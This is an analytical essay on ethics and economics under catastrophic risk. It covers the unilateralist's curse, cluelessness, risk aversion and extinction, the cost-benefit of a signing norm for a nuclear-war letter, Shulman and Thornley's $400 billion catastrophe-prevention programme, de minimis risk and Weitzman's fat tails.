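Another way is to hold a vote, or imagine how one would go, and accept the result. If the action is harmful by one standard deviation, the chance that at least six of ten independent judges approve is about 0.2%, compared with an 82% chance that at least one does. If the action is beneficial by the same amount, six or more approve about 99% of the time, so the vote would rarely block it. People can still disagree with the majority as long as they don't act on their disagreement.

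Putting a decision to a vote does more harm when most voters share the same mistake, because a vote corrects only errors that differ from person to person. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history might not have gone better if people had always followed their principle. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to defend people who act alone.

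"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" replies that the successes of people who acted alone may be easier to remember than their failures, and that the vote could include people outside the group, who might have supported Ellsberg. It also suggests that people in the past were often too deferential, so some bias towards acting alone was useful. This last reply limits the principle, because people need to know which way their own group already leans.

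*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse isn't inherent in acting alone, since people who allow for their own fallibility will be cautious anyway. That is right about ideal reasoners, and the higher bar works for the same reason. With an open letter, a simpler option for ordinary people is to ask a few experts who have read it but not signed why they haven't. This would take more than a minute, so it makes more sense for the organiser than for each signatory.

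### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even in a good vote, people can weigh only the effects that somebody has thought of. The philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in what is now Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. One of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Almost anything a person does might have consequences like this, because a delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives, and that child's descendants may include tyrants or great scientists. Lenman concluded that we know far too little about the total consequences of our acts to judge the acts by them, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

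Unforeseeable effects seem an especially serious problem for a signature, since those of spending a minute on a letter must be vastly larger than 10^-13. But Hilary Greaves argues that such effects often cancel out. Signing may delay someone and lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not signing could also lead to one, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. In those cases the unforeseeable effects have an expected value of zero, however large they are, so only the foreseeable ones count.

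Greaves thinks this answer fails when there are particular reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Distributing malaria nets saves children, for example, but it may also change population size for generations, and people disagree about whether that is good or bad. The nuclear letter raises the same problem if it might either strengthen the taboo on nuclear weapons or weaken deterrence. These effects work through different mechanisms, so there is no reason to assume they balance exactly.

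Someone in this position may be able to say only that p, the letter's chance of helping, is between 45% and 60%. The signature is then worth between −28 cents and 56 cents by the formula above. Subtracting 50 cents for the minute leaves anything from a loss of 78 cents to a gain of 6 cents. Many philosophers accept a rule that lets a person choose any option unless another is better on every probability she takes seriously. Under this rule, she may either sign or not.

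Raising the stakes doesn't help her, because it increases the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. Making signing free doesn't help either. Andreas Mogensen argues that this kind of uncertainty affects even the most carefully studied charities. He thinks that if their long-run effects matter as much as longtermists believe, the permissive rule gives no clear reason to prefer a charity that provides malaria nets to one that grants the wishes of sick children.

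The best reply is that people have to act anyway, and a person who has to choose can usually say which outcome she would bet on. If she would bet slightly more on the letter helping, she has a value for p, though a shaky one. But her bet may depend on how the question is worded, and when the stakes are enormous, a difference of one in ten million in p is enough to reverse the conclusion. It is better to look for evidence that would move p well away from 50%, or for an action that more clearly helps, such as checking a reactor's cooling system, which is very unlikely to provoke a war.

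### If survival is the risk

A letter that worked as intended would still do harm if humanity's survival turned out to be bad. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that a cautious person may have to take this possibility very seriously, even if she thinks a happy future is far more likely than a miserable one.

Pettigrew starts with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from each new species she sees. At one nature reserve she will certainly see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, which is 50 on average. It seems reasonable for her to choose the 49. A theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak allows this by giving extra weight to bad outcomes. It replaces the probability p of doing at least a certain amount of good with a smaller number, such as p^k, where k is above 1. With k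 = 1.5, which Pettigrew considers a moderate aversion to risk, the risky reserve is worth 100 × 0.5^1.5, or about 35 birds.

He then applies the theory to four possible futures, measuring their value in years of extremely happy human life. The probabilities are his, and the weights in the last column are calculated from them with k = 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
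| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10^11 | About 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Suppose a donation lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the probability of every other future proportionally. By ordinary expected value, the donation adds about a billion happy years. But with k = 1.5, the donation makes things worse, because it adds about three times as much weight to the miserable future as to the happy one. Pettigrew concludes that if k is above 1.5, hastening a painless extinction is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than preventing extinction. He is unsure what to make of this, and expects many readers to take it as a reason to reject either the longtermist's assumptions about value or the view that only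 consequences matter.

The result depends on how averse to risk a person is and how likely misery is. With k = 1.3, at which Sheila's gamble is worth 41 birds, preventing extinction is still better. With k = 1.5, it is better if the miserable future is a hundred times less likely than Pettigrew assumes, or if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable. Pettigrew found that changing the probability of extinction didn't change his conclusion.

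Pettigrew also argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously on behalf of others. He imagines a climber leading seven others, roped together, who has to decide without consulting them whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a person who exposes others to harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people dislike risk, so anyone whose choices affect all future people should be cautious too.

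Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case more simply by saying that she shouldn't expose people to serious danger without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed, even without knowing how he feels about risk in general.

They add that future people's attitudes may depend on what we choose. In their example, a woman can have a child now who will dislike risk and have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. Or she can wait and have a different child, who will love risk but is certain to have a satisfactory life. The first child's attitude would favour waiting, while the second's would favour taking the gamble. Whatever she does, the rule implies that she should have done the opposite. In *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*,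 Mogensen similarly argues that no known way of combining people's attitudes works when our choices affect who will exist.

These objections don't help someone who dislikes risk herself. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's best reply to her is that she should try to prevent the miserable future directly, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism. Whatever her attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of misery is better when it raises the chance of a happy or middling future than when it raises the chance of extinction. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully, since everyone would have to stop having children. Violent methods could leave survivors in a worse world.

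That last point is a reason to sign the nuclear letter. A nuclear war might not kill everyone, and the survivors could face generations of poverty, tyranny or further war. If the letter makes war less likely, it may reduce the chance of a miserable future as well as of extinction. Pettigrew's model leaves this out, because it assumes that preventing extinction makes every other future more likely in the same proportion. A cautious person who accepts his theory could still have good reason to sign if she is confident enough that the letter makes war less likely.

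## Working out whether a norm or public policy is worth having

Someone who is confident that a letter makes war less likely may still doubt that her community should expect every member to sign it. Rule consequentialists would compare whole codes of rules, but a group considering a single norm can ask what would change if it adopted that one. It needs to estimate:

1. how many people would act because of the norm, leaving out those who would have acted anyway and those who would ignore it;
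2. how the total effect grows with their number, which may be in proportion, with a levelling off, or all at once at a threshold;
3. what acting costs these people in time, money and attention;
4. what it costs to teach the norm, remind people of it and settle quarrels over who has ignored it;
5. how likely the norm is to do harm, and how much;
6. what the norm displaces, such as other good work or a stronger measure by a government.

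In symbols, let m people act without the norm and n people with it, and let R(n) be the total reduction in risk when n people act. Each of them bears a cost of c. Let q be the chance that the norm backfires, and h the size of the harm compared with the intended benefit. The norm is worth having if

[R(n) − R(m)] × V × (1 − q − hq) > c × (n − m) + E + D,

where E is the cost of teaching and enforcement and D is the value of whatever the norm displaces. The same test works for a public policy, with taxes and administration in place of minutes and reminders.

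### Ten million signatures

Suppose a norm leads 10 million people to spend a minute each signing a letter against nuclear war, and none of them would have signed without it. The arithmetic in this example does not come from any of the sources, although it reuses the signatory's estimate of 10^-13, the price of $3,500 per life and the value of $30 an hour. The time costs

10,000,000 × $0.50 = $5 million.

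If every signature lowers the risk by 10^-13, regardless of how many people sign, the total reduction is 10^-6. In expectation, that saves 8,000 of the people now alive, which is worth $28 million. The norm passes because its benefit exceeds its cost by $23 million. The ratio of benefit to cost is still 5.6.

But the ten-millionth signature is unlikely to add as much as the tenth. If signatures after the first 10,000 add nothing, the total reduction is only 10^-9. That saves 8 lives in expectation, worth $28,000, so the norm is far from justified. The table also covers two other possibilities. In the second row, doubling the effect takes four times as many signatures. In the last row, the letter has no effect until it has 12 million signatures.

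| How the effect grows | Reduction in risk | Lives saved | Worth | Worth − time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to signatures | 10^-6 | 8,000 | $28 million | +$23 million |
| With their square root | 3 × 10^-8 | 250 | $890,000 | −$4.1 million |
| Not at all after 10,000 | 10^-9 | 8 | $28,000 | −$5.0 million |
| Only at 12 million | 0 | 0 | $0 | −$5.0 million |

A norm can therefore attract more people than is worthwhile. In the second row, the best number of signatures is about 78,000, which produce $78,000 of benefit for $39,000 of time. The next 9.9 million take time worth far more than the benefit they add. In the third row, the organisers should look for 10,000 volunteers, who would achieve everything the norm could with $5,000 of their time.

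If there is a threshold, whether the norm is worth having depends on what the organisers know. Suppose that reaching the threshold would lower the risk by 10^-6, but nobody knows how many names that takes. The norm is then worth its $5 million cost if there is more than an 18% chance that 10 million names are enough.

The norm may also make signatures less influential. If ten million people sign every such letter, a minister can learn little from their signatures about how worried they are by this threat.

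Even in the first row, the margin of $23 million covers only 4.6 more minutes per signer, and people also need time to hear about the norm, get reminders and perhaps argue about it. If 50 million people spend a minute each reading the letter and only 10 million of them sign, the time costs $25 million and the margin falls to $3 million.

A norm also usually covers more than one letter. If people sign one every month, the year's signatures cost $60 million. If each letter that works is worth $28 million, at least three of the twelve must work to cover that cost, and the rest must do no harm.

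The letter might also make war more likely. If the harm would be as large as the intended benefit, the norm in the first row is no longer worth having once the chance of harm exceeds about 41%. If the harm would be ten times as large, the threshold is about 7.5%. A habit of signing increases this risk, because people who sign automatically don't notice when a letter is bad.

The hardest thing to estimate is probably what the norm displaces. In the survey experiments on carbon taxes, support for the tax fell when people could choose a cheap nudge. Suppose a government is considering a programme that would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a thousand times as much as the letter in the first row. If the letter makes the government 0.1 percentage points less likely to adopt the programme, the expected loss cancels the letter's benefit, and if it makes adoption more likely by the same amount,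 the benefit doubles. The letter's influence on larger policies may therefore matter more than anything else about it.

### What a government pays for safety

The $3,500 in these calculations is what a donor pays to save a life by other means. Governments usually judge safety measures with a much larger figure, the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *VSL Guidance 2013* (2013) defines it as what people would pay for reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death, and stresses that this puts a price on reducing risk, not on life itself. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million. The department gives that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

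Economists find these amounts by asking people or by observing what they do. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that American agencies rely mainly on how much extra employers pay for dangerous work, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

This gives another way to judge the norm, by asking whether it is good for the people who follow it. If 10 million signatures lower everyone's risk of death by 10^-6, an American signer gains safety worth

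0.000001 × $14,200,000 = $14.20

for a minute worth 50 cents. She should welcome the norm even if she cares only about herself. If the effect levels off after 10,000 signatures, her gain is 1.4 cents and the norm costs her more than it gives her.

Her own signature provides almost none of the $14.20. It lowers her risk by 10^-13, which is worth about 1/7,000 of a cent to her. A purely selfish person would therefore want everyone to sign but not bother to do it herself, which is one reason to have a norm or to leave the matter to a government that can tax everybody.

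Using $14.2 million per life instead of $3,500 can reverse the conclusion. At the higher figure, the 8 expected lives in the levelling-off case are worth $114 million, well above the $5 million cost. But this applies an American figure to everyone in the world, and people with less money would pay less for the same safety. Even at the higher figure, it would not be sensible to ask for ten million signatures when 10,000 would do.

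People also may not value very small reductions in risk in proportion to their size. Someone who pays $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk might pay nothing to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, or far more than the proportional 1.4 cents. The judge Richard Posner allowed for this when he assessed the chance that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth, by using a lower value per life for less probable deaths. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that a life is worth the same however small the chance of losing it, and that cost-benefit analysis is useful partly because it protects us from irrational reactions to risk. It values each life at $5 million. For 8 billion people, that comes to $40 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth would count as a cost of $40 million.

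The objection is fair if the question is how much good a reduction does. It is weaker if the aim is to respect what people would pay, which is where the $14.2 million comes from. Nobody could pay $40 quadrillion to prevent certain extinction, because that is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year, but the multiplication makes sense as a way to price small changes in risk.

### A $400 billion programme

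Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life to argue that the American government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes. They count only events that would kill at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for artificial intelligence, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The nuclear figure is fifty times his estimate of existential risk from nuclear war, because he expects that humanity would recover from most such wars. Together the three estimates give a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe in the century, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

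Their programme includes prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and funding for AI safety research. The listed costs add up to about $320 billion over a decade. Shulman and Thornley assume that the total is below $400 billion and that the programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is about an eighteenth of the risk.

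With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a catastrophe that kills 5 billion gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. The programme therefore lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points, and

0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500

Americans survive who would otherwise have died, in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the transport department's range for 2021, which gives $1.27 trillion. Since the government pays now and they assume the benefit comes only after ten years, they discount it at 7% a year:

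$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion.

This is about 1.6 times the cost. Per person, an American pays about $1,200 for safety worth almost $2,000.

Most of these assumptions are cautious. With the current value of $14.2 million per life and nothing else changed, the benefit is about $1.3 trillion. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better guess for the programme's effect. With that effect, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, they get a benefit of about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. They also calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. That share of the $646 billion is $517 billion, still more than the programme costs.

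The weak point is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a large number of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar and admit that they don't fully defend it. On the cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so the estimate has to be right to within a factor of two. On their preferred assumptions, the programme would still break even if the estimate were twenty times too high.

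The evidence is firmer for the programme's pandemic measures, because their value can be estimated without guessing about a catastrophe that has never happened. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and a pandemic of that severity has come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would then be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

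The programme is less attractive to a donor who can save lives anywhere. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million people worldwide in expectation, at about $80,000 each. That is 23 times the cost of saving a life with vitamin A, and even a 0.5-point reduction would cost $16,000 per life. This comparison doesn't refute Shulman and Thornley's argument, which is about what a government owes its own citizens. But it does mean that someone can support the programme as a taxpayer and still give her own money to something else.

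### Why future generations play a limited part

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave the vast number of possible future lives out of their main calculation. Many voters don't believe it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. Those who do believe it have to accept more than a $400 billion programme, because with enough future lives at stake, a government should also cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents never leave, or pay scientists large salaries to avoid any research that could be slightly dangerous. Citizens would soon vote out a government that did these things.

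Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government would gain little extra safety by going so far. The most effective measures, such as monitoring for pathogens, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each measure reduces the benefit of the next. In their illustration, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

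A cost-benefit analysis can still take account of future generations by counting what present people are willing to pay for their sake. The main example is a refuge in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save few people alive today, so it does badly in an ordinary calculation. But if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of humanity's future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges without charging them more than they are willing to pay. Shulman and Thornley therefore want people who care about the distant future to persuade their fellow citizens, rather than press governments to spend more than those citizens would support.

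That is an attractive limit on what a minority may demand of everyone else, but willingness to pay may be an unstable guide. In one survey they cite, 23% of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. A government that measured concern for the future would have to decide which of these answers to act on.

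The claim that extra spending would add little safety also needs more support, because the numbers in the pathogen example are invented. If an expensive measure were very effective and independent of the others, the two approaches would lead to very different policies.

### Changes in official guidance

Shulman and Thornley argue, in part, that American agencies already use cost-benefit analysis, so a government would only have to extend a familiar method to catastrophes. The official guidance has changed since 2023, mostly back towards older rules.

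The main instructions to agencies are in the White House budget office's Circular A-4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office replaced the original 2003 text in 2023, then rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the original. The 2003 text doesn't prescribe a particular value for a statistical life. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the 2003 text notes that studies had found values from $1 million to $10 million and says that the value shouldn't vary with age.

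Individual agencies have changed their methods too. In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on valuing statistical lives and went back to its earlier method. It cited flaws in the supporting evidence and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify regulations.

The Environmental Protection Agency went further and stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of limiting air pollution (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency made the change because the old figures had implied more certainty than the evidence warranted. It will keep estimating how much its rules cut emissions while it looks for other methods. Mondaq's article defends the change against some of its critics, pointing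 out that the Clean Air Act requires the agency to set limits without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of better health.

That may be right about the law, but leaving a benefit out of a cost-benefit comparison because it is uncertain has the same effect as valuing it at zero. Estimates of catastrophic risk are much less certain than estimates of the damage from dirty air. An agency that applied this reasoning to Shulman and Thornley's programme would list $400 billion in costs and no benefits in dollars.

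### Risks that regulators set aside

Regulators sometimes skip the calculation because a risk seems too small to deserve one. They call such a risk *de minimis*, after a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The idea arose because American statutes often contain absolute requirements that no agency could realistically satisfy (Fiksel, *De Minimis Risk*). A law against anything carcinogenic in food would be an example, because potentially every food raises the risk of cancer by some minute amount (Hiller 2023, *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*). Even Cass Sunstein, a prominent advocate of cost-benefit analysis, supports setting the smallest risks aside.

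Proposed cut-offs for negligible risk vary widely. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, mention one in a million and one in 10,000, while the philosopher Martin Peterson thought nobody seriously doubts that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. These cut-offs usually apply to a person's chance of being harmed, whereas the philosophers' thresholds apply to an act's chance of making a difference. By the first measure, global catastrophes are far from negligible, because an American's 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million cut-off.

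Some regulators have tried to avoid picking a number. One proposal is to ignore a risk if nobody could later establish whether it had caused harm. Lundgren and Stefánsson report a counterexample by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each kill 5 in every 1,000 people exposed. The first causes an otherwise unknown disease, so investigators can identify every victim. The second causes a disease that would have killed 10 in 1,000 anyway, so they can count the extra deaths but can't tell which people the substance killed. The third causes a disease that would have killed 100 in 1,000 anyway, so they can't distinguish the extra deaths from normal variation. The substances are equally deadly, so it makes no sense to ignore only the third. Applying the proposal would also mean dismissing nearly all work against nuclear war, since nobody can establish afterwards that a treaty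 or a letter prevented one.

Another proposal is to ignore any human-made risk no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, is natural and dangerous, and some human-made risks have no natural counterpart.

Lundgren and Stefánsson mainly argue that any cut-off leads to a dilemma. Whether a risk is negligible must depend on how many people face it, since a one-in-10,000 risk is more serious for a planet than for a village. Suppose a chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and 10,000 towns of 1,000 people each consider whether to allow it. Each town expects 0.001 deaths and ignores the risk. But if they all allow it, the country can expect ten deaths, and if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 22,000. A rule that lets every town ignore the risk therefore treats as negligible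 a risk that is almost certain to kill someone.

The regulator could instead apply the cut-off to the whole country. She would then have to include everyone the chemical might affect in future, and allow for other chemicals that people might introduce later. Nobody can do this properly, and the cut-off was supposed to save her the work of analysing small risks.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also show that a regulator who ignores small risks completely could violate statewise dominance. Suppose two playground paints are alike except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the regulator's cut-off, the regulator would treat the two paints as equally good. The regulator could also skip a safety measure that costs nothing.

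Two risk researchers, Aven and Seif, answered that the de minimis principle is still a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice" (reported in Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle*). They have a point about the practical problem. An office with 1,000 chemicals to consider and enough staff to assess 50 must leave out the other 950, and abolishing cut-offs won't help it choose which ones. But it can do better than a cut-off on each person's risk by multiplying that risk by the number of people exposed. A one-in-a-million risk to 10 million people (10 expected deaths) then comes ahead of a one-in-10,000 risk to 100 people (0.01 expected deaths).

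Lundgren and Stefánsson say that their dilemma also applies to cut-offs on expected harm, since a company could split one large project into many small applications. The office would have to group related applications, which it could do only roughly. A rough grouping seems good enough for deciding what to look at first, but it doesn't justify saying that the remaining chemicals are safe.

People also tend to confuse a negligible risk with an acceptable one. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which discusses whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, accepts that some forms of cost-benefit analysis might find it too strict to demand a yearly risk far below 10^-15, but argues that no such analysis could show a risk to be negligible. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $14.2 million, a yearly risk of 10^-15 has an expected cost of about $114 a year.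 That cost is above zero, but almost any worthwhile experiment would justify it.

A community with many letters to choose from also needs a way to choose among them. A sensible way is to judge each letter by what it could achieve with all the signatures it is likely to get. If the community considered only the effect of a single signature, it would reject every letter, including any that ten million people ought to sign.

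### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

Shulman and Thornley's method gives a finite answer because it puts a finite value on the worst outcome. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that standard cost-benefit analysis can fail to give a finite answer when a risk has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse.

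Suppose, in an example much simpler than Weitzman's, that economists measure a society's welfare as −1 ÷ c, where c is its consumption and c = 1 today. If consumption falls to a tenth, welfare falls from −1 to −10. If it falls to a hundredth, welfare falls to −100. This formula reflects the common assumption that a dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling to a tenth, a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling to a hundredth, a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling to a thousandth, and so on without end. Each possibility adds about 0.01 to the expected loss:

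(1/1,000 × 10) + (1/10,000 × 100) + (1/100,000 × 1,000) + …

The sum is infinite, as in the St. Petersburg game. A society that maximised expected welfare would therefore give up almost everything to remove the risk. With a thin tail, such as a bell curve's, the probabilities eventually shrink much faster than the losses grow, so the sum is finite.

Weitzman thought fat tails were likely wherever evidence is scarce. Even if the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide follows a bell curve, nobody knows exactly how wide the curve is. Averaging over all the possible widths, including some very large ones, gives more probability at the extremes than a single bell curve would. More observations narrow the range, but no finite number rules out the widest curves.

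The main reply is that losses have a limit. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), by the climate economist William Nordhaus, argues that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions, including that the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If it did, people should also be willing to pay almost anything to remove the tiniest chance of a fatal asteroid impact, and they aren't. The value of a statistical life also implies a limit, since a person who would pay at most $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death doesn't treat death as an infinite loss.

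Once the loss has a limit, the sum is finite. Weitzman accepted this, but he warned that the answer could then depend heavily on where economists put the limit. In the example, the expected loss is about 0.03 if consumption can't fall below a thousandth of today's level, and about 0.06 if it can fall to a millionth. With a fatter tail, he is clearly right. If each possibility is half as likely as the one before, instead of a tenth as likely, moving the limit from a thousandth to a millionth raises the expected loss from 0.3 to 39.

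Shulman and Thornley's limit is about $1.3 quadrillion, which values 183 million American deaths at $7 million each. Someone who thinks the end of civilisation would be worse than those deaths alone has to say how much worse, and a government that agreed would have to raise its spending on prevention accordingly.
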